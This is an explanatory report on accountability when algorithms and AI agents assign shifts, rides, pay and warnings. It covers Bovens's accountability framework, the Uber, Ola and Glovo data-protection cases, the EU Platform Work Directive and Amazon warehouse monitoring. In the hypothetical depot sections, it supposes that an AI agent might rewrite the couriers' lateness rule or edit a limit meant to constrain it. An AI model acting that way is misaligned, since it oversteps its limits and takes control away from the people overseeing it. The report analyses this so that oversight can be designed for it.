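# Accountability in organizations where AI agents make routine coordination decisions

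## What does accountability mean when software makes an organization's routine decisions?

Coordination decisions are routine choices about who does what, when, in what order, at what price or by which process, such as who works on Saturday, which driver takes which parcel, or what a ride costs at six in the evening. Supervisors, dispatchers and clerks used to make nearly all of these decisions, but software now makes many of them in delivery and ride-hailing companies, warehouses and trading firms. Some companies have also begun to give wider management tasks to AI agents, which are language-model systems that pursue a goal by taking actions with tools as well as producing text. Accountability in these organizations concerns who has to answer for such decisions, to whom, and with what consequences if the answer is bad.

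Research on the subject grew out of ride-hailing. *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "algorithmic management" for software that takes over managers' functions, along with the institutional arrangements around it. Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in 13 American cities. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a passenger, and could lose access to the app after too many refusals or low ratings. A few human managers in each city oversaw hundreds or thousands of drivers. The app did not explain its assignments, so drivers came up with their own explanations. One driver received a request from more than ten minutes away when three other drivers should have been right beside the passenger. The driver attributed it to a system error and declined the ride. Another would drive 17 miles to a pick-up, reasoning that no closer driver was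 on the road. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the first driver's request was actually an error.

The same techniques have since spread to factories, offices, hotels and shops. Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues (2022), in *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts*, describe them as a continuation of bureaucracy and scientific management, with far more data. In 2025, Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu published an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. According to an OECD brief on the results, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of managers in the United States said that their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 81% in France, 78% in both Germany and Spain, 76% in Italy and 40% in Japan.

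Those figures are high partly because the definition is wide. A firm counted as an adopter if it provided any of 15 kinds of tool, including some that only record working time, and many of the tools involve no AI. Tools that give instructions, such as schedules or task assignments, come closest to making coordination decisions. In the four European countries, 69% of firms had such a tool, compared with 25% in Japan. Tools that penalize poor performance were much rarer, with 14% of firms across all six countries having one.

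Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used such tools had noticed at least one problem with them. The most common, which 28% reported, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out to be wrong. The next two, at 27% each, were trouble following the software's logic and poor protection of workers' health, so the ranking means little. The accountability finding still matters because these managers use the software themselves, and more than a quarter could not say clearly who answers for its mistakes.

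### A depot with 60 couriers

In a hypothetical delivery depot, software sets the shifts and routes of 60 couriers. A depot manager deals with vans, keys and sick calls. Head office bought the software and chose its targets, and a separate company built and maintains it. One Sunday evening, a courier opens the app on her phone and finds that she has no shifts in the coming week, down from five the week before.

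The empty week could come from fixed rules. Someone at head office may have written that a courier with more than three late deliveries in a fortnight drops out of the next roster. Anyone who has the rule and her delivery record can repeat the calculation to check whether the software applied it correctly, and any harshness in the rule comes from the person who chose it.

With an optimizing or learning algorithm, people instead specify an aim, such as covering next week's expected parcels at the lowest cost, and the program searches for the roster that comes closest to it. It may use estimates of how fast each courier works, based on past data. Nobody decided that this particular courier should get no shifts. Her empty week resulted from 59 other people's schedules and a parcel forecast, and she might have kept her five shifts if the forecast had been slightly different.

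Or the depot may give an AI agent an instruction in ordinary English to keep deliveries punctual and stay within budget, along with access to the roster, the couriers' messages and the depot's records. The agent picks its own steps. It might read a customer's complaint about her, give her shifts to someone else and send her a polite message. It might also rewrite the lateness rule for all 60 couriers. Real systems mix these types. For example, an agent can call an optimizer, and a fixed rule can limit what either does.

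In 2022, Baiocco and colleagues thought that planning (setting strategies and rules in advance) was the hardest part of management to automate. They wrote that full automation existed only in science fiction, because even the most advanced platforms needed people to design and repair the algorithms and to handle exceptional cases. An agent that rewrites a lateness rule or answers a courier's complaint is doing work that those platforms left to people. The agent may not do this work well, but a firm can no longer assume that a person wrote the rule or handled the exception.

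### What would count as an account

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, was writing about the European Union, but his definition of accountability fits the depot surprisingly well. "Accountability" had become a word that nobody could be against, and he wanted a definition narrow enough to test whether it existed in a given case. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

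Bovens insisted on that last element because, he argued, an actor who faces no possibility of consequences is only offering information. He avoided the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still get people redress. Consequences in his sense can include fines, dismissal, bad publicity, or a veto that lets the forum block or change the decision.

In the depot, the first difficulty is identifying the actor. The software produced the roster, but it cannot lose its job or pay a fine, so the actor has to be a person or a company behind it. There are three candidates, and each can truthfully point to another. The depot manager first saw the roster when the courier did. Head office set targets and never looked at the courier's name. The software company delivered what head office ordered.

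The courier then needs a forum. An employee might go to the manager's superior, a union representative or an employment court, but some of these may be unavailable if the company treats its couriers as self-employed. Even a courier with access to several forums faces what Bovens called the problem of many eyes, in which different forums apply different criteria. A court would consider whether the roster was lawful, head office what it cost, and the other couriers whether it was fair, so the same roster could pass with one and fail with another.

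Suppose she does find someone to ask. The company may have a web page on how scheduling works, but Bovens would not count it as accountability, because it gives general information to the public rather than an explanation to a specific forum. He regarded transparency as only a precondition of accountability. A message that "shifts depend on demand" has the same defect, because it would be equally true of any roster.

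Questioning fails when the person who answers the courier knows no more than she does. Judgement fails when there is no standard to judge the decision by. If there is work for only 50 couriers next week, ten people will lose shifts whatever happens, and somebody has to say what would make it wrong to choose her. A lack of consequences is the hardest failure to notice. The depot manager may agree that she has been treated badly but have no way to change the roster, and the company may lose nothing by leaving it as it is.

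In the OECD survey, nearly 90% of managers say their firm has at least one measure to govern these tools, but not all of these measures pass the same test. Guidelines, the most common measure, create no forum. Almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives, but consultation gathers views before a decision is made, and Bovens classed it as participation rather than accountability. It also seems to have reached few people in the courier's position. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response from TUAC, the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, says that firms mainly consulted managers. A complaint channel comes closer to accountability, provided that the person handling the complaint can demand reasons and change the result.

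All of this depends on someone being able to find out what happened. Auditability is the degree to which a person other than the decision-maker can reconstruct and test how a decision was made. To audit a decision made by a fixed rule, that person needs the rule and the courier's record. For an optimizer, they need the version of the program, its aim and the data it used that Sunday. For an agent, they also need the instructions, what the agent read, and what it did and in what order. Auditability doesn't guarantee accountability, because a company may keep perfect logs that no outsider has a right to see. A court may also order a company to answer for a decision that nobody can reconstruct any longer.

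### Responsibility, and too many people to hold it

A depot manager who says "I'm not responsible" could mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of the word, and an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* applies his distinctions to computers. Anything that helped cause the result has causal responsibility, including the software and a roadworks crew that made the courier late. Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a position, which for the manager presumably include staffing the depot properly. Legal responsibility, Hart's "liability", concerns who must pay or be punished under the law, and under strict liability a company can owe compensation without being at fault.

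Moral responsibility makes blame fair, and it requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry (2012), which has the same title, gives three conditions that most accounts share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. If the depot manager could neither foresee the empty roster nor change it, he fails at least one of these conditions. When nobody seems to meet them, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

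People can be held accountable before that dispute is settled. A manager may owe an explanation for something he did not cause and could not have prevented, because giving it is part of his job. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum similarly advised keeping accountability separate from the duty to compensate. She also described how easily people blame the computer, because it is the nearest cause of the harm and does a job once done by a person who could be blamed. Once they blame it, they see no need to look further. The temptation is strongest when the system acts on its own decisions without a person in between.

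It was hard to identify who was responsible for an organization's decisions long before software made them. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, a 1980 article about government, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands." Many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, so it is hard to assign moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, blaming the person at the top and blaming everyone collectively, because both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to judge each person by what they had done and how freely and knowingly they had done it.

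He returned to the problem in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), which examines the excuses people give. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in a large organization, but anyone who accepts it from one employee has to accept it from the next, until nobody is responsible. Ignorance is a better excuse, but Thompson argued that executives are still responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Although head office could not have predicted this courier's bad fortnight, it could have predicted that a lateness rule would sooner or later punish somebody for a closed road.

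Bovens listed four ways a forum can deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the organization itself to account, start with the person at the top and work down, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. The organization is the obvious target for the courier, because she would not have to find out who did what. Thompson accepted fining organizations but objected to punishing only the organization, because everyone inside is then equally excused and has less reason to take care next time.

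Software increases the number of people who contribute to a decision, and those who wrote the program, supplied its data or reused its code in a new product may never have heard of the depot. It also separates fault from action, since the programmer may have made the error while the depot's use of the program caused the harm. Thompson conceded that even carefully divided blame often falls short of the damage. He proposed naming people in advance who would answer for the organization's design, watch for structural faults, and change them or recommend changes. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, and he admitted that the two conflict, since inside knowledge tends to come from friends inside. This still looks like the most useful part of his work for the depot, because a named person can answer for the lateness rule, the optimizer's objective or the agent's instructions,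 even though no one can answer for every line of every roster.

### Where people can step in

Being accountable for a design means little without some power over what the design produces. Bovens called this power "control" and treated it as broader than accountability, because orders, incentives and rules can direct conduct without anyone having to justify anything. People in the depot can exercise control at four points.

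An organization can set limits beforehand. Head office might decide, for example, that no courier loses more than a third of her usual hours from one week to the next. This is a hard limit if a separate mechanism enforces it and the scheduling system can neither exceed nor change it. An agent with access to the depot's settings might be able to edit the limit, which would then hold only as long as the agent followed it. Limits work however fast the system makes decisions, but they cover only the harms that somebody thought of.

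They can require the depot manager to approve the roster before it takes effect. He might notice the courier's empty week, but he might also have only ten minutes to read 60 schedules and no information about the reasons behind any of them.

A stop control, which trading firms call a kill switch, lets people halt the system at once while it is running. In the depot, it would freeze the current roster and restore last week's. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and one courier's missing shifts are unlikely to set off an alarm. The depot also needs a way to keep delivering parcels while the software is off.

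They can reverse the decision afterwards. The manager can give the courier her shifts back, or the company can pay her for the ones she missed. Reversal can deal with mistakes that nobody foresaw, knowingly approved or spotted in time. But it comes after the harm and does not always undo it. A manager who reverses the decision on Wednesday cannot give the courier back the Monday route that someone else has already driven.

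A person overrides software by changing or refusing a decision it has made or proposed, either at sign-off or afterwards. Every override leaves someone with a choice to explain, as does setting a figure at a third rather than a tenth, approving a roster, or leaving the system running. Human control can therefore support accountability, provided that a forum has the right to ask for the explanation.

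Reversal, unlike the other three, usually starts with the person affected by the decision. Head office sets limits, managers sign off, and whoever watches the system stops it, but a worker given no shifts is the person most likely to know that a finished roster is wrong. Contestability is her ability to challenge the decision and have it changed. She needs to know that software made it, get a reason specific enough to dispute, and reach somebody with the power to change the result. The European Union's Platform Work Directive gives people who work through digital platforms a legal right to parts of this.

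## Can platform workers find out and contest what the software decided?

Drivers and couriers began demanding explanations from platforms years before the Platform Work Directive. They relied on data protection law, which lets people ask a company for the data it holds about them and restricts the decisions software may make alone. Their requests and lawsuits have revealed a good deal about how these systems work, though usually long after the decisions were made.

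### From ride request to locked account

When a driver goes online, Uber's software uses batched matching to choose which passenger to offer. According to the compliance firm ComplyCloud, the software groups the nearest drivers and passengers into a batch and picks the best pairing within it.

The best way to pair a batch of drivers and passengers can look wrong to an individual driver. Suppose one driver is two minutes from Anna and three from Ben, while a second driver is four minutes from Anna and ten from Ben. Sending the first driver to Anna and the second to Ben takes twelve minutes in total, while swapping the passengers takes seven. The first driver therefore gets Ben, who is farther away, and the app does not explain why.

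That example assumes the software is designed only to shorten pick-ups. Drivers suspect that it also takes their past behaviour into account. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) quotes a driver who had turned down two jobs, received no more offers for a while, and wondered whether the system was "trying to ignore me". The driver felt pushed to accept the next job whether it suited or not. Drivers can't check such a suspicion from inside the app.

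When Uber launched in Britain, it calculated fares from time and distance and kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%, so drivers could work out what a trip would pay. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, starting in London. The software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers see what they will earn but not what the passenger pays, and Uber forbids them to ask. Around the end of 2024, the app began to show Uber's average share for the week, but not its share of each trip.

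Platforms also give workers scores that are less visible than passenger ratings. Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that also operated in Europe, gave its drivers a "fraud probability score" and an "earnings profile". It used both in allocating work and setting pay, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (2023), whose title misstates the court's decision. On the food delivery platform Glovo, couriers with higher scores could choose their shifts earlier, so a low score could reduce a courier's earnings even if the account was never suspended.

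Suspension is the last step. Uber's software looks for patterns that may indicate fraud, such as a driver cancelling many rides in a short time. A suspended driver finds the account locked and a message about a breach of Uber's terms. In the Dutch cases, these messages did not identify a specific act, so a driver with thousands of trips would have had to guess which ones led to the suspension.

### How drivers' data became an audit

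Binns and colleagues, most of them computer scientists at Oxford, used data protection law to learn more about Uber's treatment of drivers than the app shows. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets people ask a company for a copy of their personal data. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Because one driver's data reveals little about how Uber treats drivers in general, the researchers worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes these requests for drivers. They combined the data of 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

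The replies were disorganised, typically containing 40 to 45 files each from different parts of Uber's systems. The researchers had to work out what the fields meant using Uber's guidance, weekly earnings reports and help from the drivers. They also held a session with 15 drivers and chose what the audit would measure partly from their complaints about commission, waiting and unpredictable pay. To protect the drivers, the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers before analysing the combined data.

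Uber's share of each fare was the hardest thing to calculate. The files included passengers' fares, but no trip number linked a fare to the driver's payment, so the researchers matched them by timestamp. They couldn't do this for the year from February 2022, because Uber had changed its payment system and the fare field no longer contained what the passenger paid. The field became usable again in February 2023, just as dynamic pricing began. The audit therefore compares Uber's share under dynamic pricing with the earlier fixed 25% commission, but has no figures for the year in between.

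Uber still took about 25% of fares on average after the change, but its share rose to 29% for the median driver. Only 46% of drivers kept an average of at least 75% of their fares. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips and paid the driver more than the passenger had paid on others. Its share tended to be highest on expensive trips, where drivers earned less per minute.

When earlier media reports put Uber's share as high as 47%, a spokesman said that such figures were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the company's share had been stable for many years. The audit's mean supports this, but it hides what drivers were complaining about, as would a weekly average in the app. Uber also calculates its weekly figure differently, leaving out passenger discounts and third-party fees, so drivers cannot compare it directly with the audit's.

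Binns and colleagues also calculated how much Uber kept, after paying the driver, per hour a driver spent on a trip. This amount rose 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. It is not profit, because Uber has other costs. The researchers mention adjusting pay for inflation but not this amount, so part of the increase may reflect higher prices.

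Hourly pay depends on what counts as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. A British employment tribunal, whose view the Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted time spent logged in and available for a job. Between 2020 and 2024, drivers averaged £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before paying for fuel, insurance and maintenance. After adjusting for inflation, pay by the tribunal's definition fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, while pay by Uber's definition fell only from £37.01 to £35.91. Much of the difference comes from waiting for the next job, which in most months since 2023 took drivers more time than carrying passengers.

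Among the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The researchers found no clear difference between the two groups in experience or hours worked. Drivers who did as well as before or better accepted slightly more of the jobs they were offered.

They also tested whether experience still helped drivers predict their pay. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 details such as distance and time of day, and tested it on a later year. A model trained on 2021 trips accounted for about 84% of the variation in pay in 2022. One trained on 2022 trips did far worse on 2023 than guessing the average. But a model trained on 2023 trips worked well on 2024, which suggests that drivers could eventually learn the new pattern. The change between 2022 and 2023 is also less sharp than the researchers describe, because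 models trained on 2016 and 2017 trips predicted 2023 pay fairly well.

Uber has about 100,000 drivers in Britain, and the 258 in the study had all signed up with an organization that campaigns on their behalf. Drivers who already had a grievance may have been more likely to join. The sample roughly matched other data on drivers' ages and sexes, but that only slightly reduces this concern. The study also could not isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay. Drivers said that Uber had recruited heavily, and more drivers would mean longer waits under any pricing system. The evidence on Uber's share is stronger, because a share that varies from trip to trip is a direct result of the new system.

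The method shows what happened to fares and pay, but not why the software offered a particular driver a particular price. It is also hard to repeat, because getting the data often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. A change in one of Uber's files also removed a year of evidence on the company's share of fares.

Drivers are now using data of this kind to seek compensation. In September 2026, the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* reported a collective claim at Amsterdam's district court. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie (art. 3:305A BW)*, the claimant, a foundation, argues that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation are unlawful. The foundation hired the economics consultancy Oxera, which also used data from access requests. Oxera's preliminary estimates are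 that 66.7% of the British drivers in its data lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year, and that 48% of the Dutch drivers did, by an average of €7,508. These figures come from one side of a case that no court has decided.

### What "solely automated" means

Platform workers' claim to contest what the software decided rests mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, explains that European data protection authorities treat Article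 22 as a general ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

Most disputes depend on whether a decision was "solely" automated. If a person plays a real part in it, Article 22 and its safeguards do not apply. The related right to useful information about the logic of a decision also covers only Article 22 decisions, according to Metikoš (2023), a legal scholar who analysed the Dutch cases. A platform can therefore avoid both the ban and the duty to explain by putting a person at the end of the process, and courts then have to judge whether that person plays a real part in the decision.

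They also have to decide which step counts as the decision. In a German case about Schufa, a credit-scoring company, software calculated a score and a bank then decided whether to lend. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice argued in March 2023 that the score was the decision if the bank relied on it heavily, because the bank's step was then a formality. The court took the same view that December. The same reasoning could apply to a platform's fraud score if an employee routinely follows it.

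### The review team in Kraków

Uber said that software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of its operational risk team then examined the case and both had to agree before it deactivated an account, according to the law firm BDK Advokati. In 2021, Amsterdam's district court accepted this description and ruled that there had been meaningful human intervention, according to another law firm, De Clercq.

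The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases, two against Uber and one against Ola. In the deactivation case, it found that Uber had not shown that its employees' work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber told users in its privacy statement that it made automated decisions to deactivate people it identified as having committed fraud. Its messages to drivers did not describe any specific conduct. The reviewers worked in Kraków, Poland, and Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and never heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also could not identify any case in which the reviewers had talked to a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make it permanent.

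Uber had to show that the reviews in Kraków mattered, and it offered little beyond a description of the procedure. The court therefore did not need to find that nobody there ever opened a file. This test is more demanding than the one the district court applied, and it is useful because any company can describe a careful procedure. It also gives companies a reason to record what their reviewers looked at and how often they disagreed with the software.

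In the other two cases, drivers wanted to know how Uber and Ola made more routine decisions. The court counted several of these as automated decisions too, including ride assignment, pricing and Ola's fraud scores. This may matter more than the deactivation ruling, because a platform can have a person review every dismissal but not every ride.

According to the drivers' union ADCU, the court ordered Uber to give deactivated drivers enough information to understand and challenge the decisions, including which factors the software considered and their general weight. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 Amsterdam's district court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties in the case of two drivers, one from Portugal and one from Britain, plus €4,000 for each further day (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). The drivers had found a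 forum that met Bovens's definition, but they needed lawyers, an organization's support and several years to reach it.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million. The case began with a French complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, reports that the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" when software temporarily suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The violations took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

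Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could dispute them. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That number covers one year and leaves out drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. Even a short suspension may be serious for a driver who has rent to pay that week. The appeal will have to settle whether people made all the permanent decisions, as Uber says. If they did, the regulator's case is considerably weaker.

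### Two decisions against Glovo in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, dealt with delivery apps' scoring systems before the Dutch courts did. In 2021 it fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, €2.6 million over its treatment of about 19,000 couriers. Foodinho gave each courier an "excellence score" based partly on customer and restaurant ratings and on work at busy times. Couriers with high scores could book shifts first. The company also recorded couriers' locations every 15 seconds.

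The Garante found that Foodinho had not properly explained the system to couriers and lacked adequate safeguards to ensure accurate and fair results. Foodinho also gave couriers no procedure for reaching a person or contesting a decision, even when the system excluded them from work. The Garante ordered Foodinho to create these safeguards and to prevent unfair or discriminatory use of customers' ratings.

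The second investigation followed the death of Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old courier, after a collision during a delivery in Florence in October 2022. The next day, the company sent him an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account for failing to comply with its terms. In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million in a case affecting more than 35,000 couriers. It again found that the company used automated systems to score couriers and assign orders without properly informing them or giving them a way to get human intervention and contest the results. It also found that Foodinho had passed couriers' locations to other companies, including when the couriers were not working, and it banned Foodinho from using facial recognition to check their identities.

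In 2021 the Garante described the faults and ordered a remedy, but three years later it found several of the same faults in a system that covered almost twice as many people. These cases also show that a law covering only dismissals would miss a lot, since much of the Italian dispute was about who could book a good shift.

### Why platforms automate, and why they resist disclosure

Platforms have good reasons to automate many of these decisions. Passengers want a car within minutes, and a dispatcher who considered each match individually would be too slow. Software can also compare every driver and passenger in a batch, as in the example of Anna and Ben, whereas a person would probably send the nearest car. Delay in stopping fraud costs money, so if someone is accepting trips they never intend to complete, a platform will want to block the account before an employee has time to investigate.

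In the Amsterdam cases, the platforms argued that explaining fraud allegations would weaken their security and expose trade secrets, but the court of appeal rejected this argument. The argument is a serious one for exact thresholds, because a dishonest driver who knew that the software flagged a fifth cancellation within an hour could stop at four. But it is a poor reason for refusing to tell a driver which trips caused a suspension. A driver who committed fraud already knows what they did, and an innocent driver can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is.

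Passengers' privacy is a better reason to withhold some data. A full record of a driver's trips would reveal where passengers live and when they travel. ComplyCloud reports that, for this reason, the Dutch court accepted Uber's overviews of journey times and locations as sufficient.

A right to an explanation need not include a right to see the code. In the Schufa case, the court's adviser wanted people to receive a sufficiently detailed account of the method and the reasons for the result, and saw little use in giving them a complex formula they could not understand. In February 2025, in an Austrian case about an automated credit check, the Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the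 person may see. This arrangement seems sensible for platforms too, though it helps only workers who get as far as a regulator or court.

### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, is best known for presuming that platform workers are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls them. Its chapter on algorithmic management is more relevant here, and most of that chapter also protects people who are genuinely self-employed. Because the chapter covers systems that "take or support" decisions, it removes the main weakness of Article 22 of the GDPR, which platforms could avoid by having an employee approve what the software proposed.

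Article 7 bars platforms from using these systems to process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, to collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work, or to predict whether someone will join a union. Foodinho's tracking of couriers outside working time would fall under this ban.

Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers that they use automated systems, what kinds of decisions these systems make or support, which data and main parameters they use, and how much weight each parameter has. Platforms must also give the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. Workers must receive this information in writing by their first working day, before changes that affect them, and whenever they ask. Their representatives and public authorities can get more detail. An Uber driver might learn whether turning down jobs affects future offers. But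 the article does not plainly require platforms to disclose the passenger's fare for each trip, which the drivers in the Oxford study most wanted to see.

Under Article 10, platforms must oversee their systems. At least every two years, they must also work with workers' representatives to evaluate how individual decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take steps, which may include changing the system or switching it off.

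The same article requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Much will depend on what counts as equivalent. If the courier with the empty roster worked for a platform, her account would still be open, and the company could argue that it had merely offered her no shifts. She could answer that a week without work costs her as much as a week's suspension. National courts will probably have to decide. The article also makes no exception for short suspensions, so a similar problem arises when a platform suspends a worker for only an hour while it checks for fraud.

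Article 10 also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee the software, with the competence, training and authority to override it. It protects these overseers from dismissal, discipline and other bad treatment for doing so, since a manager may suspect that a reviewer who restores many accounts is letting fraud through. Thompson wanted overseers to be independent, and this protection gives them some legal independence, although the platform still pays their salaries. The protection cannot ensure that reviewers pay attention, which is a separate problem with any human approval.

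Article 11 lets workers contest decisions. They can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and talk to a contact person who has the authority to deal with it. If the platform suspends a worker or refuses to pay them, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to give a precise written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions.

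These rights would have helped the drivers Uber deactivated, who got reasons only by going to court, if at all. They may do less for drivers who are unhappy with dynamic pricing. A driver can ask why a trip paid £9, but the directive does not set a fair price or forbid software from setting prices, and the platform has to correct a decision after a review only if the decision infringed a right. Article 13 may be more useful for complaints about pricing. It gives workers' representatives a right to be informed and consulted before a platform introduces or substantially changes automated systems. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country also has to pay, within reasonable limits, for an expert to help the representatives.

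The directive covers only platforms, so an ordinary warehouse that uses similar software has no such duties. The GDPR still applies to the warehouse, and the EU's AI Act places separate duties on employers.

### After the deadline

Unlike the GDPR, a directive requires governments to put it into effect through national laws, which companies then have to obey. The deadline for those laws was 2 December 2026. Only four of the 27 member states met it, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists the four as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania.

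In most other countries, workers cannot yet hold a platform to Article 11. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that, just before the deadline, about half of the countries without a law were debating one and France was still drafting its own. Late governments risk fines. The European Commission urged them to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Unions also worry that some countries will use the new laws to weaken protections that workers already have.

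Germany was the only country to abstain when the governments adopted the directive, because its coalition could not agree, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026). In autumn 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, was still asking the government for a draft bill. It also suggested banning subcontracting in food delivery by requiring platforms to employ their couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher's *Employees without Employers* (2026) supports such a ban. Many couriers in Germany work for a subcontractor, while the platform runs the app that organizes their work. The directive tells member states to give these couriers the same protection as people who work for a platform directly. Even so, a courier who wants a decision explained may find that the subcontractor cannot see how the software works and that the platform denies being her employer.

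## What happens when warehouse and delivery staff can override the software?

Drivers and couriers who want a platform to change a decision often struggle to reach anyone who can. Warehouse workers usually have a supervisor on the same floor, who may be able to excuse a slow hour or ignore a staffing plan. Some workers can also depart from instructions themselves, for example by packing an order in a bigger box than the software chose. These overrides can correct mistakes that don't show up in the software's data, but they can also undo correct decisions.

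Much of what is known about warehouses comes from studies of Amazon, whose methods other companies copy. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of how Amazon's warehouse workers experience algorithmic management, notes that many logistics companies take pride in "Amazonifying" their operations.

### From a forecast to a warning

Warehouse software starts from a forecast of how many items will come in and go out. If a warehouse expects to pick 2,400 items from its shelves in the next hour and an average picker handles 80, it needs 30 pickers. If late orders raise the forecast to 2,800, it needs 35, and the software looks for five more people in quieter areas. Each picker receives tasks one at a time on a handheld scanner. The figure of 80 began as an estimate of what people normally do. Once the plan depends on it, a picker who manages 65 puts the whole warehouse behind, so supervisors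 have a reason to treat 80 as a target.

Amazon is testing a staffing system called Full Facility Load Balancing. It forecasts package volumes, recalculates how many people each area needs about every three minutes, and recommends moving workers between roles, according to goargulaainews's summary of Business Insider's reporting (2026). Internal planning documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year. Amazon disputes these numbers and says they came from hypothetical models, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). A supervisor can hardly study a plan that changes about 20 times an hour, so in practice they can only choose whether to follow it.

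The scanner also records the time of every scan, from which software can calculate a worker's pace and the gaps between tasks. The US Senate HELP Committee, which deals with labor policy, described two such measures in its investigation of Amazon. "Takt time" is the time allowed for each task, and "time off task" is time when the worker is not actively completing one. Amazon's algorithms also set productivity targets and flag employees who miss them, according to BloombergQuint. A worker named Carrie Stone told CalMatters (2024) that missing the rate led to "a write-up, or a verbal coaching".

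None of these measurements records why a worker slowed down. Ten minutes without a scan could mean that a conveyor jammed, or that the worker was helping a colleague, using the toilet or looking at their phone. Somebody has to ask why, and be able to cancel the warning if there was a good reason.

### Who could cancel a warning

Amazon says that most processes in its facilities allow human oversight or intervention, but workers told BloombergQuint that the system could dismiss them with little more than an automated email. Maju Kuruvilla, a former Amazon engineering executive, said the company had noticed that bosses sometimes became little more than "faces behind laptops" hurrying through the building. Such a manager may have the authority to excuse a slow shift without knowing whether the worker deserves it. The Senate committee found that Amazon required low-level managers to audit workers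 and listed this among the company's methods of pressing people to move faster, so the person best placed to cancel a warning was also responsible for keeping up the pace.

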